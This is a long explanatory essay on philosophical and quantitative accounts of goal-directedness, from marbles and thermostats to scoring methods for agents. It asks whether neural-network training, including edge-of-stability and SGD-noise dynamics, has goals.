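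In the best-known objection to historical accounts, a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp. It walks to the kitchen and opens the fridge, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on Butlin's account it has no goal in doing so. Butlin accepts this and says the replica would not immediately be an agent. Since he thinks machines become agents gradually as they learn, he could add that the replica would soon become one.

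This reply is consistent, but it makes goals a poor guide to what a system will do, since the best way to predict the replica's next move would be to treat it like the original. History is more useful for distinguishing success from error, because a trait can fail to do what it was selected for. Koons also mentions John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's forward-looking version of the Darwinian account, which bases a trait's function on what the trait is apt to contribute to survival. On this account, the replica's heart would have a function from the start.

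### An outcome that is good for something

Bedau thinks the systems in the equilibrium problem lack goals because their behaviour need not be good for anyone or anything. To test this, he imagines two cases in which a marble in a bowl moves as it did before, but its behaviour is now useful. In the first, the marble and bowl are an animal's organ of balance, which keeps the animal steady as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the second, people place the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. He argues that in both cases the marble has a function and is part of a goal-directed system.

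The marble gains a function because the animal and the people can benefit, not simply because it now belongs to a more complex system. Bedau argues that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

For Bedau, water is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's interests, which don't depend on what anyone else values. The plant need not want the water. Bedau's bathtub vortex can't be better or worse off, so water isn't good for it in this sense.

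Bedau's value condition excludes an ordinary rock, but it doesn't exclude a rock that happens to roll into a gap in a dam and save a village. This is consistent with Bedau's claim, which is only that value is necessary for a goal. Some other condition must exclude this rock, and Wright's second clause would do so, since the fact that rolling would save the village is not why the rock rolled.

A harder problem is that some goals benefit no one. People have spent years trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass, which is impossible. Bedau concedes in a note that the behaviour need not actually be of value, because a suitable person may merely have believed or intended it to be. This covers the circle-squarers, but not a smoker who sees no good in the next cigarette and reaches for it anyway.

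The concession also makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose someone puts a marble in a bowl because they believe it brings luck when it settles at the centre. The marble passes the test, at least if that person counts as suitable. Yet Bedau says that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom does not make the marble goal-directed.

Another objection is that values are not part of nature and observers only project their feelings onto it, as the philosopher J. Baird Callicott holds. Bedau answers that his account links goals to value but leaves open what value is, so if value is a projection, goals are too. He adds that the relevant value need not be moral. People can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier, and few would call the answer a matter of feeling. Whether or not value is a projection, measuring a marble's motion more closely could not reveal that it has a goal.

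### Systems that must keep themselves going

Bedau does not explain why a plant has interests and a stone does not. A possible explanation is that a plant has to keep working to exist. Barandiaran and Rama contrast organisms with rocks, tables, cars and clouds. An organism uses a flow of energy to rebuild the parts that direct that flow, and it dies if it stops, whereas a rock stays intact without doing anything.

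Barandiaran and Rama derive standards of success from this organization. The heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs depend on it and the heart depends on them. These dependencies also determine how fast each part should work. For instance, someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster. The account doesn't refer to evolutionary history, so the replica from the swamp would have goals as soon as it was alive.

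It also doesn't require every goal to serve the body directly. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river that deepens its own bed, since each repetition makes the next one easier. They regard a single habit as more like a parasite than a subject. A web of interdependent habits can set standards for each habit in it, and an action fails when it conflicts with the rest of the web. Their example is the A-not-B error, in which infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place reach there again after watching someone hide it in another. The reach is a mistake because it conflicts with the infant's own goal of getting the toy.

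López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, likewise define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", roughly activity that tends to keep the system's own organization going. They consider a return to an attractor too weak a test of agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurring ways. They look instead at where the standards for this behaviour come from. A cell's own processes regenerate the cell, whereas a person decides what a thermostat is for. On their account, an agent must not only be goal-directed but also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.

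If missiles and thermostats have goals, a system can have a goal without maintaining itself. Tugby observes that a heat-seeking missile overcomes obstacles as it pursues its target, much as a falcon pursues its prey. But the missile does nothing to maintain itself, and hitting the target destroys it. A thermostat keeps a room warm, which does nothing to rebuild the thermostat.

López-Díaz and Gershenson can reply that such devices have only the purposes people give them. They follow Daniel Nicholson, who holds that a designer or user assigns the function of a hammer, a thermostat or an engine, while the parts of an organism serve the organism itself. They caution that this difference alone does not separate every organism from every possible machine. A machine that found its own fuel and rebuilt its own parts, for example, would be hard to classify.

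### Designers' purposes

The reply relies on a distinction between derived and intrinsic purposes. A system has a derived purpose if someone designed it or uses it for something, and an intrinsic purpose if the purpose belongs to the system whatever anyone intends. A derived purpose can differ from what the system actually does:

| System | Purpose people gave it | Outcome it tends towards despite disturbances |
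|---|---|---|
| Marble and bowl used as an instrument | Measuring how stable a surface is | Marble at the bottom of the bowl |
| Clock | Showing the time | No final state |
| Weapon with a design fault | Hitting the enemy | Hitting innocent people |
| Missile that formed by accident | None | Hitting a source of heat |

The faulty weapon example comes from Rosenblueth and Wiener, who used it in 1950 to argue that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. Tugby adds that on theories like theirs, a system that came about by accident could still have a goal if it was organized in the right way. On these theories, a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a particular goal. Tugby also notes that explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intention explains one goal-like notion by another, which doesn't help someone trying to explain goals in terms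 of mechanisms.

The four accounts differ on what the weapon's goal is, if it has one. If it stores a description of its targets that fits innocent people, it represents hitting them as its goal. If selection by its designers is enough to give it a purpose, that purpose is to hit the enemy, and it malfunctions whenever it hits anyone else. On Bedau's account, hitting innocent people can't be its goal if doing so neither benefits anyone nor was meant to. On the self-maintenance account, the weapon has no goal of its own, however persistently it pursues people.

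The square-root program shows that a designer's purpose can even appear in a system without affecting it. If the programmer adds the gradient step by mistake instead of subtracting it, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.996 and continues towards 0. The programmer still wants √2, and the variable called "objective" still measures how far the square of the estimate is from 2, but this variable rises from 1 towards 4 as the estimate moves away from √2.

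## Is goal-directedness a matter of degree, or of description?

Goal-directedness may be a matter of degree or of description, but neither view justifies inferring that a system has a goal because it descends a loss. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, a rock can have a very small amount of it, and if it depends on how we describe things, anyone may describe a rock as having a goal. Either way, there is no sharp line between rocks and goal-seekers, so saying that a system "has a goal" is almost uninformative unless we add how much of a goal it has, or why a description without the goal would do worse.

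### Levin's continuum

Flint placed the ball and the robot on one scale of robustness, and McShea granted the ball in its bowl a little goal-directedness. The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, goes further and finds a minimal kind of goal-directedness throughout physics. His framework, TAME, ranks systems by what someone has to do to change their behaviour:

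| System | How to change what it does |
|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuild the hardware |
| Thermostat | Rewrite the set point, without knowing how the device reaches it |
| Animal | Train it with rewards and punishments |
| Person | Give a convincing argument |

Levin insists that only experiments can show how goal-directed a system is. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but supposing that it knows which to do doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour or build a better one. By contrast, Newton's laws alone aren't enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go.

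He argues for a continuum because evolution never produced a parent without preferences whose offspring suddenly had them, and because bioengineers can build hybrids between any two systems that someone proposes to separate. *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization* lists gradualism as one of TAME's three principles. The other two are that no material is privileged for minds and that experiment is preferable to philosophical debate.

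Even if goal-directedness increases gradually, with no sharp line between systems that have it and systems that lack it, some systems may have none at all. Similarly, some heads have no hair, even though no single hair turns a bald man into a hairy one.

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) do accept that some things have no intelligence. They require at least persistence and plasticity, which they find in a thermostat but not in a chunk of granite. This doesn't strictly withdraw the earlier claim, which was about goal-directedness, not intelligence. Their definition of plasticity includes reaching a goal from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed. A marble in a bowl meets the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on whether bending the bowl counts as changing the marble's goal.

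### The path of least action

The best-known argument for goals in basic physics uses the principle of least action. A moving body's action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole trip. If we fix where and when the trip starts and ends, the body takes a path whose action stays almost the same when the path is changed slightly. For a thrown stone, that path has the least action of any possible path.

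Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram stone straight up, it lands one second later, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. The real flight peaks at 1.25 metres and has an action of about −4.2 joule-seconds. The action would have been 0 if the stone had stayed on the ground for that second, and also 0 if it had risen twice as high in the same time. So it can look as if the stone were heading for its landing place by the route with the least action.

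But the physicist specified the landing place. If someone catches the stone halfway, the path up to that point also has the least action for its own endpoints, and so does every other piece of the flight. The principle therefore doesn't single out the landing place as a goal. Newton's laws also give the same path from the throw alone.

The principle of least action also applies to systems that don't descend any function of their state. For example, a frictionless ball that swings forever obeys the principle but never settles. Anyone who counts least action as a goal must therefore attribute goals to such systems too, even though the triviality objection could not use them as examples.

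### Surprise, pebbles and governors

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle gives a similar description of things that persist. A system that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. We can then define

surprise = −ln (long-run probability of the state).

The principle describes such a system, roughly, as tending to reduce its surprise. A theorist treats the system's internal states as encoding a guess about what lies outside it. Free energy is the surprise plus a penalty for how far this guess is from the best possible inference. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

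A marble shows how little this can require. Suppose that heavy friction slows the marble and small random jolts keep it moving about near the bottom of its bowl. If V(x) is its potential energy and T measures the strength of the jolts, the long-run probability of finding it at x is proportional to e^(−V(x)/T). It follows that

surprise = V(x) ÷ T + a constant.

Apart from the jolts, the marble reduces its surprise by rolling downhill. With V = x² and T = 0.5, its surprise is 2 units higher at x = 1 than at the bottom. Surprise here is just potential energy in different units. The principle also allows steady circulation among equally probable states, so it can cover noisy versions of the cycles that descend no potential.

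Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between Pebbles and Organisms*, call this kind of generality a worry about pebbles. If the principle applies to a pebble as well as to an organism, it captures nothing specific to living things. They therefore also require autonomy, a version of the self-maintenance condition. This excludes the pebble, but only because of the added condition, which also excludes homing missiles.

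Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, worked through a less trivial case, the Watt governor. They modelled the steam engine, treated the governor as if it were using that model, and derived equations in which it reduces prediction errors. They concluded that the model belongs to the observer's description and need not exist as a representation inside the governor. They also worried that nearly any system can be described this way, which would limit what such descriptions can explain about minds, though they still valued them as a modelling tool.

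In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), Friston proposed grading these systems by temporal depth, which is how far ahead they model the consequences of actions they have not yet taken. Some systems model no such consequences and only respond to their present circumstances. Levin's scale has a similar dimension, which is how far the goals a system can pursue extend in space and time. He suggests that a rat cannot care what will happen two months from now in the next town, whereas some people work for outcomes after their own deaths.

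Temporal depth separates a marble from a chess player, but if an observer can attribute a model to a system that contains none, as with the governor, the observer can also attribute a deep one. A better test would use two situations that are alike now but lead to different results later, as Levin's example of a dog behind a fence suggests. If the dog goes round the fence when there is a gap at the end and stays put when there isn't, it is responding to more than the pull of the food in front of it. The dog must be able to learn about the gap, but that is easier to establish than the depth of a model in an observer's equations.

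### Can a scale that includes everything explain anything?

A scale of goal-directedness can be informative even if every system has a place on it, if systems at different places behave differently. Everything has a temperature, but temperature is not trivial, because thermometer readings vary and predict what will melt. Saying only that an object has some goal-directedness is uninformative in the same way as saying only that it has some temperature.

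Levin's experiments on flatworms show what a useful reading would look like. When a planarian is cut into pieces, each piece normally regrows one head and one tail. Levin's group hypothesized that the cells' electrical voltages store the body plan that regeneration works towards. They changed the voltage pattern in intact, one-headed worms, and when they later cut the worms up, the pieces grew into two-headed worms. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces kept growing into two-headed worms, without further treatment or any change to their genes. The researchers could work out what to change from the idea of a stored target, but not from the claim that the worm has "a little goal-directedness".

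Levin and Resnik propose efficiency of control, or how much a person achieves for the information and effort they put in, as a more immediate sign that they have treated a system at the right level. This sign is unreliable on its own, since a light tap can dislodge a boulder and one push of a lever can make a player piano perform an entire waltz. The worms are more impressive because their cells also deal with cuts in many different places, while the piano could not deal with tears in its paper roll. Efficiency therefore has to be combined with the older tests of persistence and flexible means, which still count some marbles as goal-directed to a minimal degree.

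Levin and Resnik also hold that a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools work well on it, which is the same view as the second reply.

### Dennett's lectern

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are right to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. He called this strategy the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from how the system is supposed to work.

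In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined someone claiming that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern behaves exactly as this theory predicts, but we could already predict that it would stay where it was, so the belief and desire add nothing. Similarly, saying that a rock on a slope "wants to reach the hollow" adds nothing, because we can already predict from physics where it will stop.

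Dennett can answer the triviality objection just by pointing out that we lose nothing if we describe the rock without a goal. Unlike the conditions in earlier sections, this answer doesn't require finding a property that the rock lacks.

*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau and co-authors, applies Dennett's approach to two further cases. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is well on the goal-directed side. It plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would list an enormous number of weights.

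### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A device description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts actions that serve it. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged with suitable weights, give to the behaviour someone has observed, and let A be the same for the agent descriptions. If we start out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

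P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D).

The researchers tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the last move and the square ahead. Their agents head for a balloon, with some mistakes. The table gives −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better prediction:

| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
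| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The difference of about 6.85 means that the straight path was about 940 times as probable under "agent" as under "device". Both descriptions predict the random path poorly, and "device" wins only because it does slightly less badly.

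In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the devices' 64.5 (lower is better). Agents that could switch goals scored 30.3, much better than the devices. The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, and only the observer's list of possible agents had changed.

The weights matter too. In an idealized version, the researchers give each description a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter ones count for more. But a programmer can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a general program that works out the agent's best actions. If that program takes 1,000 bits, agent descriptions can never gain an advantage of more than about 1,000 bits, however long the observation lasts. One remedy is to penalize slow programs. The researchers point out that this could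 make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the planning in agent descriptions, so they suggest an extra penalty on goals. Observing the triangle doesn't determine how large these penalties should be.

The experiments are also small. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau's team tested the method only in simple gridworlds.

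### Scoring a mouse and a marble

Matt MacDermott and his co-authors develop Dennett's idea into a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They start with a causal model, pick a variable that might be a decision, and pick a utility function that it might serve. They then ask how much better that utility function predicts the decisions than pure chance does:

score = highest average of [ln (predicted probability of the action taken) − ln (1 ÷ number of options)].

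For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), and one chooses the β that fits best. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The word "highest" allows for agents that are more or less competent. For each level of success, these predictions assume nothing about the behaviour beyond the utility it achieves. If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

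Take a mouse with cheese on its left or right, equally often. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The predicted probability of moving towards it is then

e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)),

which equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

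Predicting at chance gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott's team regard this as reasonable, since consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but mention that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

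We can also score a marble placed on the left or right side of a bowl. Its first movement is the candidate decision, and the utility is 1 if that movement takes it lower and −1 if it takes it higher. The marble always moves lower, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If we distinguish 360 directions instead of two, and only the steepest one has the higher utility, the score rises to ln 360, or about 5.9. But if the utility depends on where the marble comes to rest, the score is 0, because every first movement leads to the bottom.

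The marble can do so well because the score compares the goal with chance, not with a physical description. Dennett denied the lectern a goal because a physical description predicted its behavior equally well. Orseau's method does include physical descriptions in the comparison, but its user must specify which devices are available and how much each should count.

Every deterministic policy gets the highest score for some utility function over its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They also prove that a system scores 0 for goals about things it cannot affect. Neither safeguard excludes the marble, because its movement affects its height.

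A high score for a variable also doesn't show that the variable is the system's final goal. The team prove that if a decision affects a target only through some intermediate variable, the score for that variable is at least as high as the score for the target. For example, the mouse's score for reaching a particular square can be at least as high as its score for getting the cheese it finds there.

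### Mice without cheese

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test the score against some odd cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*:

- In the first, the grid contains no cheese. No movement does better than any other, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering about.
- In the second, a stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so its "best" behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
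- In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the first case makes the definition too permissive, because any system would count as directed at anything it cannot influence. The formula doesn't support this, since it gives every policy a score of 0 in that case. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a tie at zero doesn't show that the definition is too permissive. They accept that the stone may already score 0 and is not itself a challenge.

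The grid without cheese shows that the score can miss a real goal. A mouse may search every corner for cheese that isn't there, much as Scheffler's cat waits at an empty hole. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence from the chosen variables, so a score of 0 need not mean that there is no goal. One could add grids with cheese and see what the mouse does in them. Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a 2025 proposal by Everitt and co-workers, who first estimate a system's abilities and then assess how fully it uses them for a task.

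The black hole is the extreme case of an effect that MacDermott's team found in their experiments. On a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target from one square to four. The best policy's score with respect to the official reward fell as the task got easier, because more policies would succeed by accident. When every policy succeeds, the score reaches 0. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result still depends on how we model the situation. If the model records how soon the mouse arrives, a mouse that hurries towards the black hole can score above 0.

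Looking for the goal inside the system might avoid these choices. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers trained to identify the task from a network's raw weights did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique internal signature, since different weights can perform the same task. Their result supports a weaker conclusion, because it covers only a few kinds of classifier and very simple tasks. In a purely linear network, for instance, multiplying the layers together gives a single rule, which might reveal the task even if the separate weights do not.

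### Does dependence on a frame make goals arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues think an observer can't avoid any of these choices. To decide whether something is an agent, the observer must first settle where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could cause its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They call these commitments a reference frame. For example, a person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on what the person is doing with it. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the rule.

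Abel and colleagues' point about goals goes back to work on inferring rewards from behaviour. A reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a system does, because it makes every action equally good. The rolling rock's behaviour is consistent with that reward, and also with a reward for rolling downhill. Choosing among the possible rewards requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of that principle arbitrary.

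"Arbitrary" is too strong if it means that any choice is as good as another. The speed of a train depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the platform as our frame, we can still be wrong about the speed. Physicists know how to convert speeds between frames and which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They suggest that frames might be selected for their predictive or explanatory power, which would make the choice less arbitrary than their wording implies.

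*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is similarly permissive. It treats the intentional stance as optional, allows many interpretations of one system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be separated from non-agents even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. But we can still discover how well a model fits. For example, given Orseau's lists of agents and devices, it is false that a goal best predicts the behaviour of the triangle that runs in circles.

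An observer who knew all of physics and could calculate without limit could predict both people and rocks without mentioning goals. Dennett considered Martians of this kind in *True Believers* and argued that they would still miss something objective. When a stockbroker places an order for shares, many different movements of the fingers or voice would have placed the same order. If the Martians followed only the particles, they would not see what these movements have in common.

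A rock could also have reached the same hollow by many different paths, and "loose rocks roll downhill" covers them all without mentioning a goal. But we can't describe everything that would have counted as placing the order without mentioning what the stockbroker was trying to buy.

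## How does neural-network training fare on these tests?

Neural-network training does little better on these tests than gradient descent on a one-line function. It recovers from many disturbances, and engineers can easily give it a new target, but it doesn't clearly meet any condition that a thermostat fails. The premise that training descends its loss is also only roughly true, because the loss often rises from one step to the next.

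### What is under test

"Training" can mean the update rule alone, the rule together with a particular loss and data set, or the computer that runs it. The rule alone has no target, since it lowers whatever loss an engineer supplies. With a particular loss and data set, the target is the parameter settings where that loss is low. The running computer also draws electricity, saves copies of the parameters and sometimes crashes. If we include the engineers who restart the computer and adjust the training settings, the system is goal-directed on almost any account, but only because the engineers are goal-directed.

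The verdicts below apply to the training rule together with its loss, data and settings such as the step size. They do not apply to the trained network, which may have goals even if the training process has none.

### When a step must lower the loss

A loss is β-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, so β limits how sharply the loss can curve. For gradient descent with step size η, the descent lemma says

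L(new) ≤ L(old) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient at the old parameters. The slope alone would give a fall of η‖∇L‖², and curvature can take back at most η²β‖∇L‖²/2 of it. If η is below 2/β, the step must lower the loss, unless the gradient is already zero.

For the loss (θ − 3)², β is 2, so the threshold is a step size of 1. At θ = 0 the gradient is −6. The lemma's upper bound on the new loss is 9 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 5.76 with η = 0.1, and 9 + 1.1 × 0.1 × 36 = 12.96 with η = 1.1. Gradient descent reaches exactly these losses because the loss has the same curvature everywhere.

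The lemma uses β, an upper bound on the curvature everywhere. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives an exact version that replaces β with the average curvature along the step, weighted towards its start. The loss falls if and only if that average is below 2/η.

### The edge of stability

The curvature of a neural network's loss varies with position and direction. The sharpness at a given point is the largest curvature there in any direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). One might expect engineers to choose a step size η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η.

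Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training does not work this way at practical step sizes. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the exact gradient from all the training examples. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. Once it passed 2/η, the parameters swung back and forth more and more widely until the loss jumped, but the runs did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η, while the loss rose and fell over short periods and declined over long ones.

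Avoiding this regime takes many more training steps. The researchers trained VGG, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they approximated infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training took 329 steps. They also reset the step size to 1 ÷ sharpness at every step, so that the loss always fell. This did worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

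A network with two weights shows what happens. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. At those points the sharpness is 2(a² + b²), so it is 8.5 at (2, 0.5) but only 4 at (1, 1). With a step size of 0.3, the threshold 2/η is about 6.7. If gradient descent starts very close to (2, 0.5), it moves away:

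| Steps taken | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 0.000025 |
| 9 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| 13 | 1.51 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 19 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.00012 |

The weights then converge to a point where the sharpness is about 5. Training has moved from an almost perfect setting, through very bad ones, to another setting where the loss is no lower than at the start.

Why do the swings not grow forever? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on earlier work that traces this to the way curvature itself changes across the landscape. Suppose the parameters w swing a distance x to either side of their average position, along the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient then contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The swings to each side cancel, but this term does not, because x² is always positive.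 The average position therefore follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared swing. Wider swings push the parameters harder towards flatter regions, where the swings shrink again. The researchers call this averaged path the central flow.

In a test on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. From then on, the central flow stayed close to the actual parameters, while pure descent of the loss drifted away from them. The loss also provably never rises along the central flow. But the derivation of the flow is informal, and the flow becomes less accurate at large step sizes and covers only full-batch training.

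This makes training more like the ball in the valley. The training loss rises and falls like the ball's height, while the loss along the averaged path never increases, like the ball's energy. An objector who says that training descends its loss should therefore add "on average", but the claim that a ball descends needs a similar qualification if the ball overshoots the bottom.

### A set point that nobody chose

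In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network until its sharpness settled at about 200, and then cut the step size so that 2/η became 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped rising only when training was back at the edge of stability. So training, like a thermostat controlling temperature, holds the sharpness near a particular value, restores it after a disturbance, and moves it to a new value if an engineer changes the step size.

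The 2021 paper describes gradient descent as "trying" to increase the sharpness (the quotation marks are the paper's). No engineer had included sharpness in the loss. If persistence and retargetability were enough for a goal, training would have the goal of keeping the sharpness near 2/η, and we would have at least as much reason to attribute that goal to it as the goal of low loss.

Litman shows that much of this follows from arithmetic. Adding up his formula for the change in loss over a whole run gives

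sum of [(step length)² × (2/η − curvature along the step)] = 2 × (total fall in loss).

The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the right-hand side is limited. If the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. This need not hold when the run settles down and the sum stays finite. For (θ − 3)² with η = 0.1, the sum is only 1, and the curvature stays at 2 although 2/η is 20.

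Training does not always reach the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews earlier studies by Kalra, Barkeshli and others, which found that whether it does depends on the step size, the network's width, its initial parameters and how the step size is raised at the start.

Large language models are the most important recent test. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models with up to 787 million parameters during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They call the edge of stability "prevalent but not universal". It disappeared when the step size was small enough, for example late in a run, or when each step used too few examples. They also found that the loss persistently curved downwards in some directions, so the parameters were not at a minimum.

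### Noise and a different potential

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, model it as descent of the loss with random jolts. The strength of the jolts depends on a temperature T, equal to the step size divided by twice the batch size. They assume that the process eventually visits each parameter setting with a fixed long-run probability, and define a potential from it:

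Φ = −T × ln(long-run probability).

Training therefore spends most of its time where Φ is low. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ matches the loss if and only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions.

Suppose the loss is ½x² + ½y², and the jolts have a variance four times as large along x as along y. If we set the variance along y to 1 in suitable units, then Φ = x²/8 + y²/2, which ranks some settings differently from the loss:

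| Setting | Loss | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Training spends more time near (2, 0), although the loss is higher there.

The noise in real training is far more uneven. In networks trained on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR, Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise was confined almost entirely to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions. Under a further assumption about the forces involved, they prove that the most likely paths are closed loops. To look for these loops, they trained a small network for 100,000 passes through its data and discarded the first 1,000. They found slow periodic components, whereas purely random noise would have had no preferred frequency.

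A run that goes round a closed loop does not descend any function of its parameters, including the loss and Φ. In this model, the quantity that falls is the average of Φ minus T times the entropy, which is a property of the probability distribution over many possible runs. A similar quantity falls as ink spreads through water. Engineers could in principle calculate Φ from the gradients and the noise, but they don't specify it in advance as the function to minimize, so if descending a potential gave training a goal, it would not be the goal they chose.

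This evidence has limits. In the most striking example, the parameters circle a saddle point (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others), but this example is a two-parameter system that Chaudhari and Soatto constructed. They also acknowledge that engineers usually train for only a few passes through the data, which may be too short for long-run probabilities to matter. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) has since proved that at least one steady distribution exists under its conditions, but it proves uniqueness only for a variant with extra noise.

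Later work supports the broader point that noise changes what training favours. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives an effective loss with a correction favouring flatter valleys. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that simple thermal relaxation generally describes training poorly. In one of its examples, the training labels change at random from step to step, which can produce gradients that push the parameters away even from points where the loss on the true labels is zero.

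### Recovering from damage

In the two-weight network, suppose someone overwrites a with 0 when the weights are at (2, 0.5). The loss jumps from 0 to 1, and the slope along a becomes −1, so a grows and b soon grows too. With small steps, the weights end at about (0.94, 1.06), a different setting that also has zero loss. But if someone overwrites both weights with 0, the gradient is zero and the network stays there with a loss of 1. Almost any small change to the weights from outside would let training reduce the loss again.

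Pruning is a harsher test because it removes a weight permanently. If a is fixed at 0, a network that outputs ab always outputs 0, so it cannot recover. A larger network that outputs ab + cd can recover if c and d are slightly above zero, because training will increase cd until it reaches 1. Both networks use the same update rule, so the difference in recovery comes from the spare weights. Similarly, a ball rolling down a valley can get past a blocked channel only if the valley has another one.

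Researchers have also disturbed real runs by changing their settings during training. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured the curvature of each mini-batch's own loss along its own gradient. In small image classifiers, the average of this curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size. They then increased the step size or reduced the batch size partway through training. Before the average reached 2/η, these changes only made the parameters jitter more widely. After it reached 2/η, they caused a "catapult", in which the loss shot up and the parameters moved to a flatter region, where training continued. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) applies similar disturbances to training with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and finds the same kind of regime.

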